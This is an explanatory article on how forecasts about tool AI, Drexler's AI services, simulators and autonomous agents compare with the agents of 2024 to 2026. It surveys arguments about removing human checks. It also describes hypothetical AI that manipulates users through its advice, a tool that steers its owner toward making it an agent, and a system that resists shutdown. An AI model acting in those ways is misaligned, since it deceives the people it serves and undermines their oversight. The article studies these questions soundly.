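# Tool AI, AI Services and Simulators: How Predictions of Non-Agentic AI Fared Against the Autonomous Agents of 2024 to 2026

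## What separates a tool, a service, a simulator and an agent?

Tool AI, AI services, simulators and agents are four ways of describing what an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system does and how much it leaves to people. Between 2012 and 2023 several writers expected capable AI to inform people, to perform limited jobs on request, or to predict text without goals of its own. Others expected users and competition to turn such systems into agents that act independently. From late 2024 developers trained language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to operate computers and work for hours on their own, so the predictions can now be compared with real systems. The comparison depends heavily on what the four terms mean, and people use them loosely.

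### One bug, four systems

Suppose a company's online shop sometimes charges sales tax twice at checkout. The bug is somewhere in a few hundred thousand lines of code.

A tool AI computes and displays answers or plans and leaves every action to a person. For example, a programmer pastes in suspect code, and the tool displays a likely cause and a corrected version. The programmer decides whether the correction is sound, then enters, tests and deploys it. In a 2012 essay quoted in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that a tool calculates the best action and displays it, while an agent calculates the best action and carries it out.

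An AI service performs a kind of task on request, within limits on time, resources and scope. The company sends the bug report and the code to a bug-fixing service. The service may search, edit and test hundreds of times on its own machines, but the job ends when it returns a patch (a file of proposed changes) with the test results. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) defines services as "tasks performed to serve a client". The client can be another program, so the bug-fixing service might call a testing service. Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS) treats general intelligence as a growing collection of such services.

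The term "simulator" describes what a language model is, whatever job someone gives it. In pretraining, developers take a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, feed it passages from an enormous collection of web pages, books and program code, and have it predict the next fragment of text. After each prediction, they shift the numbers slightly to make the real fragment more probable. No one instructs the model to repair software during this process, but the collection contains many bug reports followed by programmers' replies. When the model receives the shop's bug report, it therefore continues the text as a programmer would, and the continuation may include a working fix. If the surrounding text looks like a forum full of bad advice, the continuation may include bad advice.

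A simulator is a model trained to predict text, viewed as able to imitate many characters without sharing any of their goals. The pseudonymous writer janus proposed the term in a 2022 essay, which the blog Astral Codex Ten explains for general readers. A character the model imitates is called a simulacrum, and a lasting one, such as a chat assistant, is also called a persona.

An agent chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal, observing the results as it goes. For example, an agent told to get a checkout working might read the error logs, reproduce a double charge, edit the code and run the tests. When one fails, it edits the code again. It then deploys the new version and checks the next hour's payments for more double charges.

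These four words describe three aspects of an AI system, so one product can fit several of them. "Tool" and "agent" concern who acts, "service" concerns how far the job extends, and "simulator" concerns what pretraining produces. The agent that repairs the checkout may run on a model that started out as a simulator, and the company may buy it as a service with a fixed budget and a deadline. Drexler allowed for this overlap and described agents as "a class of service-providing products".

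The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided AI systems differently in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence 15* and its sequel summarise it, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for another, a sovereign autonomously pursues objectives that may be long-range, and a tool is not designed to pursue goals. Bostrom thought that genies and sovereigns differed only slightly, and that each type could more or less emulate the others.

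### From continuing text to completing a job

Pretraining teaches a model to produce what people would probably have written next, which is often different from what works. Developers close some of that gap with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries things, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To train for bug fixing, they can collect thousands of broken programs, have the model try to repair each one, and score each attempt by whether the program then passes its tests. Nobody has to write down the steps of a good repair. If an unusual order of work passes more tests, training makes the model more likely to use it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the general scheme as a cycle of observation, action and reward. The score can also come from people, as when human raters marked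 a chat assistant's answers as good or bad.

"Reward" here means a number that the training procedure uses. Drexler points out that the learning algorithm performs no actions, and that the trained system does not learn from the actions it takes. A finished bug-fixing model can therefore repair code without any further learning, and using RL to train it does not by itself establish that it pursues a score.

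Neither kind of training gives a model access to the shop's files. That takes a scaffold (or harness), the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold runs each command the model writes, returns the result as text, and prompts the model for the next one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model can have very different agentic properties depending on its environment and scaffold. The shop's model is a tool when it has only a chat window, but it can be an agent when it is connected to the code repository and the deployment system.

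### Five properties in one word

The term "agent" has no settled definition. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), some writers apply it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require the use of tools, planning, or some control over the order of work. The paper adopts the minimal definition, under which the program that only displays a fix for the checkout is an agent. At the other extreme, *Mind The Gap* (2026) quotes a European Commission definition of agentic AI as a system of several agents, each with its own subtask. A single program that finds, fixes and deploys on its own would not qualify. So a prediction that AI will remain non-agentic could be false under one definition and true under the other.

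The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought "agent" might finally have a widely enough agreed definition to be useful jargon. That may be right among people who build software, but the agreement does not seem to extend to academics or regulators. It is safer to treat the word as covering five separate properties. An agent in the fullest sense acts on the world, takes many steps without approval, works over long periods, has an open-ended goal, and holds its ability and its goals in one system. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

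A deployed patch differs from a displayed one because it acts on the world. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) sorts 177,000 tools that developers had published for AI agents by whether they permit perception, reasoning or action. Reading the shop's logs is perception, analysing them is reasoning, and changing the live checkout is action. The boundary is not entirely clean, because advice also has effects once somebody follows it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore credit a chat assistant with some causal power, exercised through people, but rate it below a system that can make the change directly.

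Autonomy is how much a system does before a person approves, corrects or stops it. An agent might edit and test code freely but ask a programmer before every deployment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as distinct from agency. A program that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision has high autonomy, though it may change very little. Another program may be able to change its surroundings a great deal and still seek approval at each step.

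Working over long periods is different from working without approval, since a program can take five hundred unapproved steps in a minute, or work for a week with a sign-off every evening. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time the task would take a skilled person. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes or spend all night on it, and either way it will fail on about half of such tasks.

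A goal may be bounded or open-ended. A bounded task has a defined end, budget and scope. Drexler's example is translation, which ends when the translated text is delivered, however much knowledge of history or chemistry it drew on. "Fix the double tax charge" is also bounded, whereas "keep the shop profitable" has no natural end. Definitions of agency conflict on this point. In Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's 1997 definition, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reproduce, an autonomous agent pursues "its own agenda". The six-part model that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) takes from Bommarito and colleagues includes termination, a defined stopping condition, among the properties of agency. A complicated goal can still be bounded. A self-driving taxi balances safety, speed, comfort and traffic law, but its trip ends at an address.

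The remaining property is unity, which means that a single system holds both general ability and one set of goals. The company could instead have one component that searches the code, another that writes patches, a third that criticises them and a plain program that passes work between them. Drexler argued that people carry over assumptions from biology, where organisms are distinct individuals that must act in the world to survive. He considered continuous existence and world-oriented agency optional for engineered systems of components. Unity is a weak indicator of danger, though. *Mind The Gap* argues that a system's capacity for harm depends on its tool permissions and the loop in which it runs, not on how many models exchange messages. A group of models that can deploy patches could therefore do more harm than a single very able model that can only display text.

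### Why a single yes or no misleads

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists four characteristics associated with greater agency: reaching a goal without being told how, affecting the world without a person in between, behaving as if built for a particular objective, and planning over long horizons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly grade actual systems on scales from 0 to 5 for autonomy, efficacy (how far a system can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks it can handle).

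| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5, but it can affect only a Go board. The Waymo car scores highest on autonomy and efficacy but can do little except drive. Sorting the four systems into agents and non-agents would lose most of the information in the table. The two researchers assigned the grades by judgement, and they present their efficacy scale as a rough guide. The four scales also don't match the five properties exactly, because none of them measures unity and a goal's complexity is a poor indicator of whether it is open-ended.

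*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment on how people assign blame, using scenarios in which the AI's autonomy changed while its efficacy, generality and goal complexity stayed the same. Forecasts also need to be judged separately on each property they concerned. For example, a writer who expected AI to do bounded jobs under close human approval made two predictions, and companies might keep the jobs bounded while dropping the approval.

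### Forecasts, advice and verdicts

A forecast that something will be built is wrong if nobody builds it, but advice to build it is not wrong merely because people ignored it. If every company let agents deploy code unsupervised, a prediction that programmers would keep that job would have failed. The recommendation that they keep it could still be right, and a bad deployment might strengthen the case for it.

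Many of the texts both forecast how AI will develop and recommend what to build. Karnofsky wrote that a tool ought to be "our default picture" of how artificial general intelligence would work, a forecast reprinted in Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He also claimed that a system in tool mode would be far safer than one in agent mode, which is a reason to prefer tools whether or not anyone builds them. In his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler called the model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He thought the overlap was fortunate, because developers would more readily adopt safety strategies that fit the direction in which they were already moving. His advice therefore depends partly on his forecast. If commercial incentives turned out to favour something else, developers would have to give up more to follow the advice than he supposed,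 though it might still be worth following.

Each forecast gets one of four verdicts: held, held in part, failed, or cannot yet be judged. For example, one prediction is that a person will approve every software change before it goes live. It held if companies using AI ordinarily require that approval. It held in part if, say, banks require approval while small firms let agents deploy without it, and it failed if deployment without approval has become normal. It cannot yet be judged if nobody has collected usable evidence on how companies deploy code, or if the evidence conflicts. Predictions about systems far more capable than any that exist also cannot yet be judged, because the agents of 2024 to 2026 can offer only indirect evidence about them.

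## Why did some expect AI to remain a tool, and others not?

The dispute over tools and agents grew out of a charity evaluation. In 2011 and 2012 Holden Karnofsky was deciding whether GiveWell should recommend the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that warned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. The institute expected an AGI to maximise some fixed quantity, its utility function, and to become too powerful for anyone to stop, so it wanted to work out a "Friendly" utility function in advance. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky objected that the institute had assumed, with hardly any argument, that an AGI would be an agent.

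### The Google Maps argument

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no single quantity that the program tries to maximise, and so no reason for it to trick the driver.

Karnofsky had sketched a general version a year earlier in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute. In the published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), the "Google Maps AGI" is a program of a few lines. It turns the user's request into a scoring rule, then predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data and scores it. The last line reports the highest-scoring action. An agent would differ only in that line, so anyone able to build the agent could build the tool instead. Karnofsky thought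 that only the prediction step needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

Holden Karnofsky expected AGI to be a tool for two reasons. First, practically all existing software could run as a tool, and software kept surpassing people in new domains while remaining one. Second, he thought, though without high confidence, that intelligence consists of separable steps, in which a system considers and scores actions before executing any. He compared connecting a tool to something that acts with hooking a car up to Google Maps, which he told Jaan Tallinn was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

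Karnofsky expected AGI to begin as a tool and people to extend its autonomy as testing justified it. One objection was that a system might need to act to gather data. He answered that it could recommend what to collect, and that its owners could drop particular human reviews once experience showed that those steps worked. In a later online comment, he described a similar routine for plans. People would print the plan, question the program about the plan's effects, adjust it until it looked safe, and carry it out by other means. After enough good results, he wrote, "more automation may be called for".

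Tallinn thought tool AI was an unstable starting point. A trivial "master" program could query the tool in a loop and execute each answer, which would make the combination an agent. Developers would also be tempted to ask the tool how to improve its own code. And if several groups had such systems, each would face pressure to cut the time its system spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed that the loop was probably easy to add and that the pressure would exist, but he thought the pressure mattered little because the first reckless owner could ask the tool for superweapons and win without giving it any autonomy.

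That answer supported Karnofsky's case against funding the institute more than it supported his forecast. If competitors do cut the waiting time, the systems stop being tools. By the end of the exchange, Tallinn thought there was less than a 10% chance, and probably below 1%, that the first AGI would be a Google Maps AGI that had no side effects and was never used to create another kind. He took Karnofsky's estimate to be above 99%. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough for their purposes.

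### Trouble inside the planner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered on its behalf in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Much of his reply concerned the phrase "just make suggestions", which he argued sounds simple in English but stops seeming simple when someone has to program it.

Yudkowsky argued that a program planning cures or business strategies could not check every possible action, just as Google Maps does not check every route. It would need shortcuts to decide which plans to look at, and its answer would depend on those shortcuts as well as on the user's request. He also doubted that copying human prediction onto faster hardware would be enough. People needed about thirty years of mathematics and purpose-written code to prove that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in twenty moves or fewer, and a tool that outdid them would also have to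 do original research and write programs.

Reporting the answer is also a problem. Suppose the tool displays a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Nobody can check by eye how the protein folds, so the user must trust the plan. If the designers then require explanations that people accept, the program has to choose its words by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky adapted a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the report accurate and costs nothing.

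Karnofsky wanted a tool AI to display its results with a fixed procedure that optimises nothing. Yudkowsky doubted that a program could explain an alien, superhuman plan without considering how people would understand different statements. They disagreed about how far finding a plan can be separated from displaying it. The two steps are easy to separate for a route on a map, and the driver can judge the result. But if nobody understands a plan, having a person approve it adds little protection.

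Yudkowsky answered the forecast itself with counterexamples. A computer doesn't ask permission before it reallocates memory, a car adjusts its fuel mixture without a prompt, and factory robots carry out movements rather than just suggesting them. People notice the software that talks to them, but he considered it a special case. Developers usually leave human advice out because it costs too much or adds too little. He also said that AI programmers were generally keener on self-driving cars than on "just" doing Google Maps. Waymo now operates such cars, which supports his point. He argued that a planning tool was neither the obvious default nor easy to make safe, but not that it was impossible or even the wrong choice.

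Nick Bostrom extended the worry about internal search in *Superintelligence* (in a passage reprinted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*). He argued that a tool versatile enough to replace an agent might need planning so powerful that it would behave like an agent without anyone intending it. In that case, he thought, it would be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers could more easily see the criteria that determined its output.

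Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked on AI systems that only answer questions, argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that a tool's advice could lead to its becoming an agent. For almost any goal, a good plan makes effective use of the owner's resources, including the AI itself. A sufficiently clever planner might therefore recommend that its owner turn it into an agent with that goal. The recommendation could be indirect, such as a complicated plan that copies the software into an agent, or an arrangement under which people consult the tool constantly and always obey.

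Several readers objected. One proposed that an instruction to do a finite task and stop would rule out any lasting agent. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits when the tool stops but not what the plan contains. He conceded that he had shown the result only for a toy case, and that the real question was how far it generalised. The argument assumes a planner that includes itself among the available means and an owner who follows the plan. It is a reason to be suspicious of a tool's recommendations, but weak evidence about what companies will build, because an owner who wants an agent can make one without being advised to.

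### What it costs to wait for a person

In 2012 one reader of a repost, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, predicted that tools "won't remain mere tools for long", because systems that act are faster and more capable. The independent writer Gwern Branwen published the fullest statement of this case, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, in 2016 and later revised it. The essay's economic half starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it gets faster.

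Take a 60-minute repair to the shop's checkout code, in which the AI works for 45 minutes and a programmer checks the result for 15. If *h* is the human share of the original time and the AI part becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

Here *h* is 0.25. If the AI runs ten times faster, its part takes 4.5 minutes and the whole job takes 19.5, about 3.1 times as fast as before. However fast the AI becomes, the job still takes at least 15 minutes, so it can't become more than 4 times as fast.

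| Speed of the AI part | Total with the check | Gain over 60 minutes | Total without the check | Further gain from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 min | none | 45 min | 1.3 times |
| 2 times faster | 37.5 min | 1.6 times | 22.5 min | 1.7 times |
| 10 times faster | 19.5 min | 3.1 times | 4.5 min | 4.3 times |
| 100 times faster | 15.5 min | 3.9 times | 27 seconds | 34 times |

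The last column matters most for the forecast, because removing the programmer saves a quarter of the time while the AI is slow, but nearly all of it once the AI is a hundred times faster. Better AI thus increases the benefit of removing the person, even if the AI's work is somewhat worse than the pair's. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, in which firms compete to place orders fractions of a second before their rivals. If a person accounts for half the delay in a decision, faster software can at most double the speed. Gwern was therefore not surprised by the collapse at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted before its staff could work out what had gone wrong.

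Amdahl's law measures elapsed time and leaves out the harm done by mistakes. Suppose the programmer's check catches a serious fault in one repair out of twenty, and each missed fault takes ten hours to put right. Dropping the check saves 15 minutes per job but adds 30 minutes of later work on average, so the company should keep it. If only one repair in a hundred has such a fault, the average later work falls to six minutes, and the check takes more time than it saves. The company could also check only one job in five, which would cut the average human time to three minutes per job. Amdahl's law explains the pressure to reduce checking, but how much a firm reduces it depends on error rates and the harm errors do, which differ greatly between a shop and a hospital.

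Gwern argues that the person's contribution often shrinks as well. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves the program suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click. Karnofsky had expected teams of people and computers to surpass unaided people before computers did so alone. Chess fits that expectation, but the team's advantage was temporary. Chess also has exact rules and undisputed results, so people may remain necessary for longer in jobs where it is hard to tell good work from bad.

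People who supervise a machine can lose the skill they need to correct it, as happens to drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking. There can also be too few supervisors. Gwern cites the United States Air Force's difficulty in recruiting and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones, and signs that operational pressure was leading them to approve decisions without scrutiny. Gwern expects regulation, fear of rare disasters, and the risk that many systems fail together to slow the shift to agents but not to remove the pressure behind it, and predicts that buyers will systematically prefer agents unless agents are considerably worse.

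One of the essay's commercial examples supports the claim less well. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning, which took account of later effects on the viewer. The lead researcher called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The new system was still a tool, because both systems only displayed recommendations and a person did the clicking. But its objective now included moving viewers toward "a different state", so it steered them over a longer period.

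Gwern makes a similar point about Karnofsky's example, Google Maps. Google presumably experiments on its users to increase usage, and drivers who follow its directions change the traffic, which Google then collects data on. Across a whole city, Google Maps may be closer to an agent, even if it is a tool for each driver.

### Can acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be better at learning and at drawing conclusions. An earlier form of it, by Yudkowsky, appears in Karnofsky's own objection, as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints it: an AI needs goals to decide how to think and which knowledge to acquire. Gwern turns this into a long survey of machine learning. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* sorts "actions" by where they occur:

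- **During a computation**, a network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to continue, and when to consult an external memory.
- **During training**, an algorithm can choose which examples to study next and how much to adjust the network after each.
- **In gathering data**, it can request the examples that would teach it most.
- **In design**, it can search over network structures and settings that engineers would otherwise choose by hand.
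- **In an environment**, it can run experiments and learn from the results.

A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. For example, suppose every item in a row is labelled "no" below some unknown point and "yes" above it. A learner that receives labelled items at random needs roughly 100 of them to locate the point to within 1% of the row, while one that chooses each item needs about seven, because it can halve the remaining range every time. In general, the number of examples needed falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. Gwern cites this as a toy result, and real problems seldom divide so neatly.

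Other examples concern situations missing from a fixed dataset. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength. Programs trained only on human games can respond badly to certain bad strategies, because people don't play them and the program has never seen how to answer them. A system learning to grip objects with a robot arm would learn little from recordings of random movements, which would contain almost no successful grips, but it can make progress by trying a movement and using the result to adjust the next attempt.

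The essay also offers what it calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it behave exactly like a tool. Agents can therefore use every strategy open to tools, as well as others, and having more options cannot make the best one worse.

Gwern says the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and to stop, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of exploration to outweigh its drawbacks. Without these assumptions, more options can make learning harder, and a developer with a limited budget may end up with a worse system. The proof also shows only that the agent is "at least as good" as the tool, and Gwern accepts that a reader could agree with it and still believe that tools and agents will be equally intelligent. It compares only performance, so it has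 no bearing on whether the better performer is safe to release.

The word "action" is also a problem because it can cover choices made inside a computation, such as concentrating on part of an input, which a chat assistant can do without being able to change a file. AlphaGo learned by playing millions of moves, but the finished system could still show its preferred move to a person who decides whether to play it. The evidence is strong that trial and error improves learning, but much weaker that the finished product must act without approval. To support the second claim, the essay relies on cases where the system has to keep acting to find out what it needs to know, such as by running a new experiment. Karnofsky's tool could propose the experiment and wait for approval, though this would cause the delay that Amdahl's law describes.

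### Which kind of agent?

Karnofsky changed part of his view within a few years. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled having thought that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about the values of advanced AI. He gave up that explanation as he got to know AI researchers. He changed his mind about the experts and the importance of the risk, but that does not mean he abandoned the forecast that AGI would begin as a tool.

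After 2018, several writers asked what "agent" had to mean for the older arguments about AI danger to hold. In *Will Humans Build Goal-Directed Agents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguished acting from pursuing a goal, since a system trained to imitate a person may act in the world without aiming at an outcome of its own. He granted that people want AI so they can achieve their goals, but replied that only the person and the AI together need to be goal-directed. This reply weakens as AI becomes much more capable, because people then do better to delegate most decisions to it. Shah thought people would likely be tempted to build goal-directed agents and saw this as a reason to look for alternatives, but he did not think that intelligence implies goal-directedness.

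Richard Ngo reached a related view in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He broke goal-directed agency into six traits: self-awareness, planning, choosing actions by their consequences, caring about large-scale outcomes, coherence and flexibility. He did not think that intelligence automatically brings these traits. A language model might learn to answer questions that no person can answer and still lack them, unless its training selected for them. His forecast therefore depended on how developers would train the systems, and it can be checked against later training methods. Gwern, by contrast, held that the search for intelligence itself pushes developers towards agents.

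Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, questioned the arguments for danger more broadly in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He objected to judging the agents that engineers would actually produce by the range of possible agents, most of which might behave badly. He argued that engineers develop a system's abilities and goals in the same process and can notice faults in both along the way. He also doubted that a single general system would suddenly appear in a world with little advanced AI. None of these objections ruled out AI that acts as an agent.

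Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, made the case for expecting agents in more detail in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He was concerned with highly capable systems that make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that understand what it would mean to gain power over people. He gave three reasons to expect them: planning and awareness of the wider situation are useful for many tasks, the most efficient training methods might produce them, and they might arise as by-products of sophistication. He judged that there was a 65% chance that such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070 and, if they were, an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them. Although he was worried about catastrophe, he therefore left a one-in-five chance that the incentives to build them would not be strong.

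Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, pointed to that gap in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022). She noted that "goal-directed" can describe systems ranging from a perfectly consistent maximiser, which would rearrange anything to increase its score, to those that usefully bring about certain results in some circumstances without such consistency. Buyers have a clear reason to pay for the weaker kind, but it doesn't follow that they have a reason to pay for the stronger. In the checkout example, a company gains from software that finds the double charge, repairs it and deploys the repair at night, but has no evident use for software that would resist being switched off because a shutdown might lower the shop's future sales. Grace accepts most of Gwern's economic argument, including the pressure to remove the programmer, but disputes what kind of agent would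 replace the programmer.

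## What did the AI services model predict?

Three years before Grace asked what kind of agent would replace the programmer, Eric Drexler, an engineer with a background in nanotechnology, expected that many limited systems, each doing one kind of job, could together do any job. He wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* as a series of documents that he shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published the collection in January 2019. Its forty sections overlap, and Drexler often makes a bold claim in one and qualifies it in another.

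### AI research as a collection of jobs

In 1966 I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines could design even better ones, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often pictured a single program that rewrites itself. Drexler thought the explosion could happen but saw no natural role in it for a self-rewriting program. He argued that new AI comes from research and development, which consists of tasks. He expected that if AI keeps advancing, it will gradually automate and speed up human tasks of every kind, including those that people still do in AI research.

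By 2017 researchers had programs that searched for better network designs, training settings and rules for adjusting a network, although people still decided what the programs should search. Writing a training algorithm, devising a test and designing a chip take different skills, and none of these jobs needs a system that can do everything. Automating each job speeds up work on the others. Improvements across the field therefore lead to further improvements, without any single machine having to improve itself.

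Drexler explained general ability in the same way, equating general intelligence with the ability to develop new abilities. If a customer wanted something that no existing service does, a service for developing services could interpret the request, ask questions, propose a design, build and test it, and then monitor and upgrade the result. More specialised services would handle each step. The services together could eventually supply whatever a customer asks for, even though no single one can do everything. Drexler summarised this in his slides for a January 2019 workshop as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI", where the letters stand for "comprehensive" and "general".

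Section 39 suggests how such a collection might find the right service. A neural network can turn a request into a long list of numbers, which works like a position in a space with many dimensions. It can also give each service a position close to the requests that the service handles well. If *t* is the list for a task and *s* the list for a service, a common measure of how well they match is the cosine of the angle between them:

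(*t* · *s*) / (|*t*| |*s*|).

A value near 1 means that a request and a service match closely, and a value near 0 means that they have little to do with each other. A request to translate a German chemistry paper would land near the translation services, and nearest to one that knows chemical vocabulary. If no service is close enough, the request goes to a slower service that builds a new one. The Chinese company Alibaba already used a similar method to match customers with products among billions of items. The idea was speculative as a design for general AI, and Drexler said that services could still be seen as covering a space of tasks even if engineers found a better way to match requests to services.

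Drexler also separated building a service from using it, with self-driving cars as his example. A thousand cars that each drive 50 miles a day collect 50,000 miles of experience daily, as much as one car would collect in almost three years. A central service can train new software on all of that experience, test it and send it to every car. No car needs to learn on its own, and the software in each car stays fixed between upgrades. He compared such a system to a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories but still solves hard problems.

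### Translation, engineering design and cancer research

Drexler used translation, his example of a bounded task, to argue that a system with broad knowledge of the world need not have broad aims, although people often assume it will. He cites a Google experiment in which a single network with 278 million parameters handled twelve language pairs almost as well as the best networks trained on one pair each. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages also produced similar patterns inside the network. The network had broader knowledge than one trained on a single pair, but its task was still to translate text.

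Nobody had to define translation formally, because systems learned the task from training examples and scoring. Training for efficiency narrows a system further, since computing power used for anything else adds cost without improving the translation. Drexler compared this with car design, where optimising a race car produces a vehicle that cannot carry a load of passengers. He left open how many other jobs resemble translation.

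Engineering design is a harder case. A useful design system has to model the world, make plans and discuss them with people, abilities that Bostrom thought could make even a question-answering system dangerous. Drexler divided the work among components. If a city wants a footbridge, one component turns the officials' words and sketches into a rough concept, and another turns the concept into technical specifications. A third generates possible bridges, simulates them and scores them in a loop. Others screen the best designs and compare them with rivals. The officials revise their requirements along the way, which Drexler counted as part of the job because it is how the system learns what they want.

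That still leaves Yudkowsky's worry that a planner would choose its words for their effect on the reader. Section 25 of the report distinguishes two ways to score advice. Let *V* be the value of the outcome if the client follows the advice, and *p* the probability that the client does. If rejected advice is worth nothing, a system scored on results tries to maximise *p* × *V*, so it gains by persuading the client. Scoring the system on *V* alone removes that incentive.

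For example, an honest report on a bridge worth 10 might have a 40% chance of acceptance, and a flattering report on a bridge worth 6 might have a 90% chance. If the reports are scored on expected results, the flattering one wins by 5.4 to 4. If they are scored on value if accepted, the honest one wins by 10 to 6. The second method removes one motive for manipulation, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's other concern, that officials may be unable to understand the design. Drexler also expected competition to favour systems with appealing advice, as it already favours false news stories that attract attention. He was therefore advising developers to use the scoring rule, not forecasting that they would.

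Drexler's broadest example was biomedical research. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler answered that nobody needs to give one system that job. Cancer research includes developing laboratory techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, allocating funding, reviewing proposals and treating patients. Laws and institutional rules already require human oversight of much of this work. One AI system could propose an experiment, another could look for faults in it, and a third could predict which parts people would object to. Drexler found it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as a single task for one system to learn.

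### Five claims that events can test

Five of Drexler's conclusions are definite enough to compare with later events.

| Claim | Sections | Forecast or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can best build broad ability by combining focused components | 17, 38 | Forecast about design, and also advice |
| AI research can become automatic without agents | 10, 28.6 | Forecast about what is possible |
| General, self-modifying agents offer no compelling value over services | 12 | Forecast about practical value |
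| Competition hands tactical decisions to AI, with little reason to hand over strategic ones | 27 | Forecast about behaviour |
| Bounded tasks and independent components make dangerous goals and collusion avoidable | 19, 20 | Mostly advice, resting on a forecast that it would work |

The alternative to building systems from focused components is end-to-end training, in which developers train one network on a whole task, from raw input to final result, and let it work out the steps in between. Drexler accepted that this had produced startling advances in game playing and in controlling movement. He doubted that it would produce one system able to converse, drive and do AI research, because he could not see which inputs, outputs and scores would train it well for all three. Researchers had found it hard to transfer skills even between similar video games.

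Separate components can also learn from situations outside the job at hand. Children rarely chase balls across roads but often chase them in playgrounds, so a component that has learned about people in many settings could help a driving system that has seldom encountered a child running into the road. Human organisations divide knowledge in a similar way. Chemists and accountants, for example, can train separately because their subjects overlap little.

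Drexler's claim is hard to test because of one of his examples, a Google translation network in which a managing part sends sentence fragments to a few of several thousand small subnetworks that specialised during training. Developers train that network as a single system, so if its subnetworks count as components, a single general model could also confirm the claim. The claim is easier to test if it covers only systems that developers assemble from components with known tasks. This stricter reading also fits the rest of the report better, because he relied on known components to make systems easier to test and control.

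In Section 28.6, Drexler calls agents "products, not development tools". On this view, AI research may produce agents but doesn't need agents to run it. Elsewhere he wrote that highly capable services "will (or readily could)" come before equally capable general agents. "Will" makes this a forecast that fails if general agents come first, while "readily could" claims only that developers could build the services first, which could be true even if they didn't.

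Drexler also expected people to move from technical work to describing tasks and judging results. Some critics thought that competition would push people out of AI research altogether, because waiting for them slows the work. Drexler replied that people can delay research by taking part in every experiment, but need not do so when they set its aims or monitor its products and use of resources, because the research continues in the meantime. He limited this reply to basic research, such as work on training methods. He wrote that applications that affect the world directly would often need extensive human involvement and would bring different risks.

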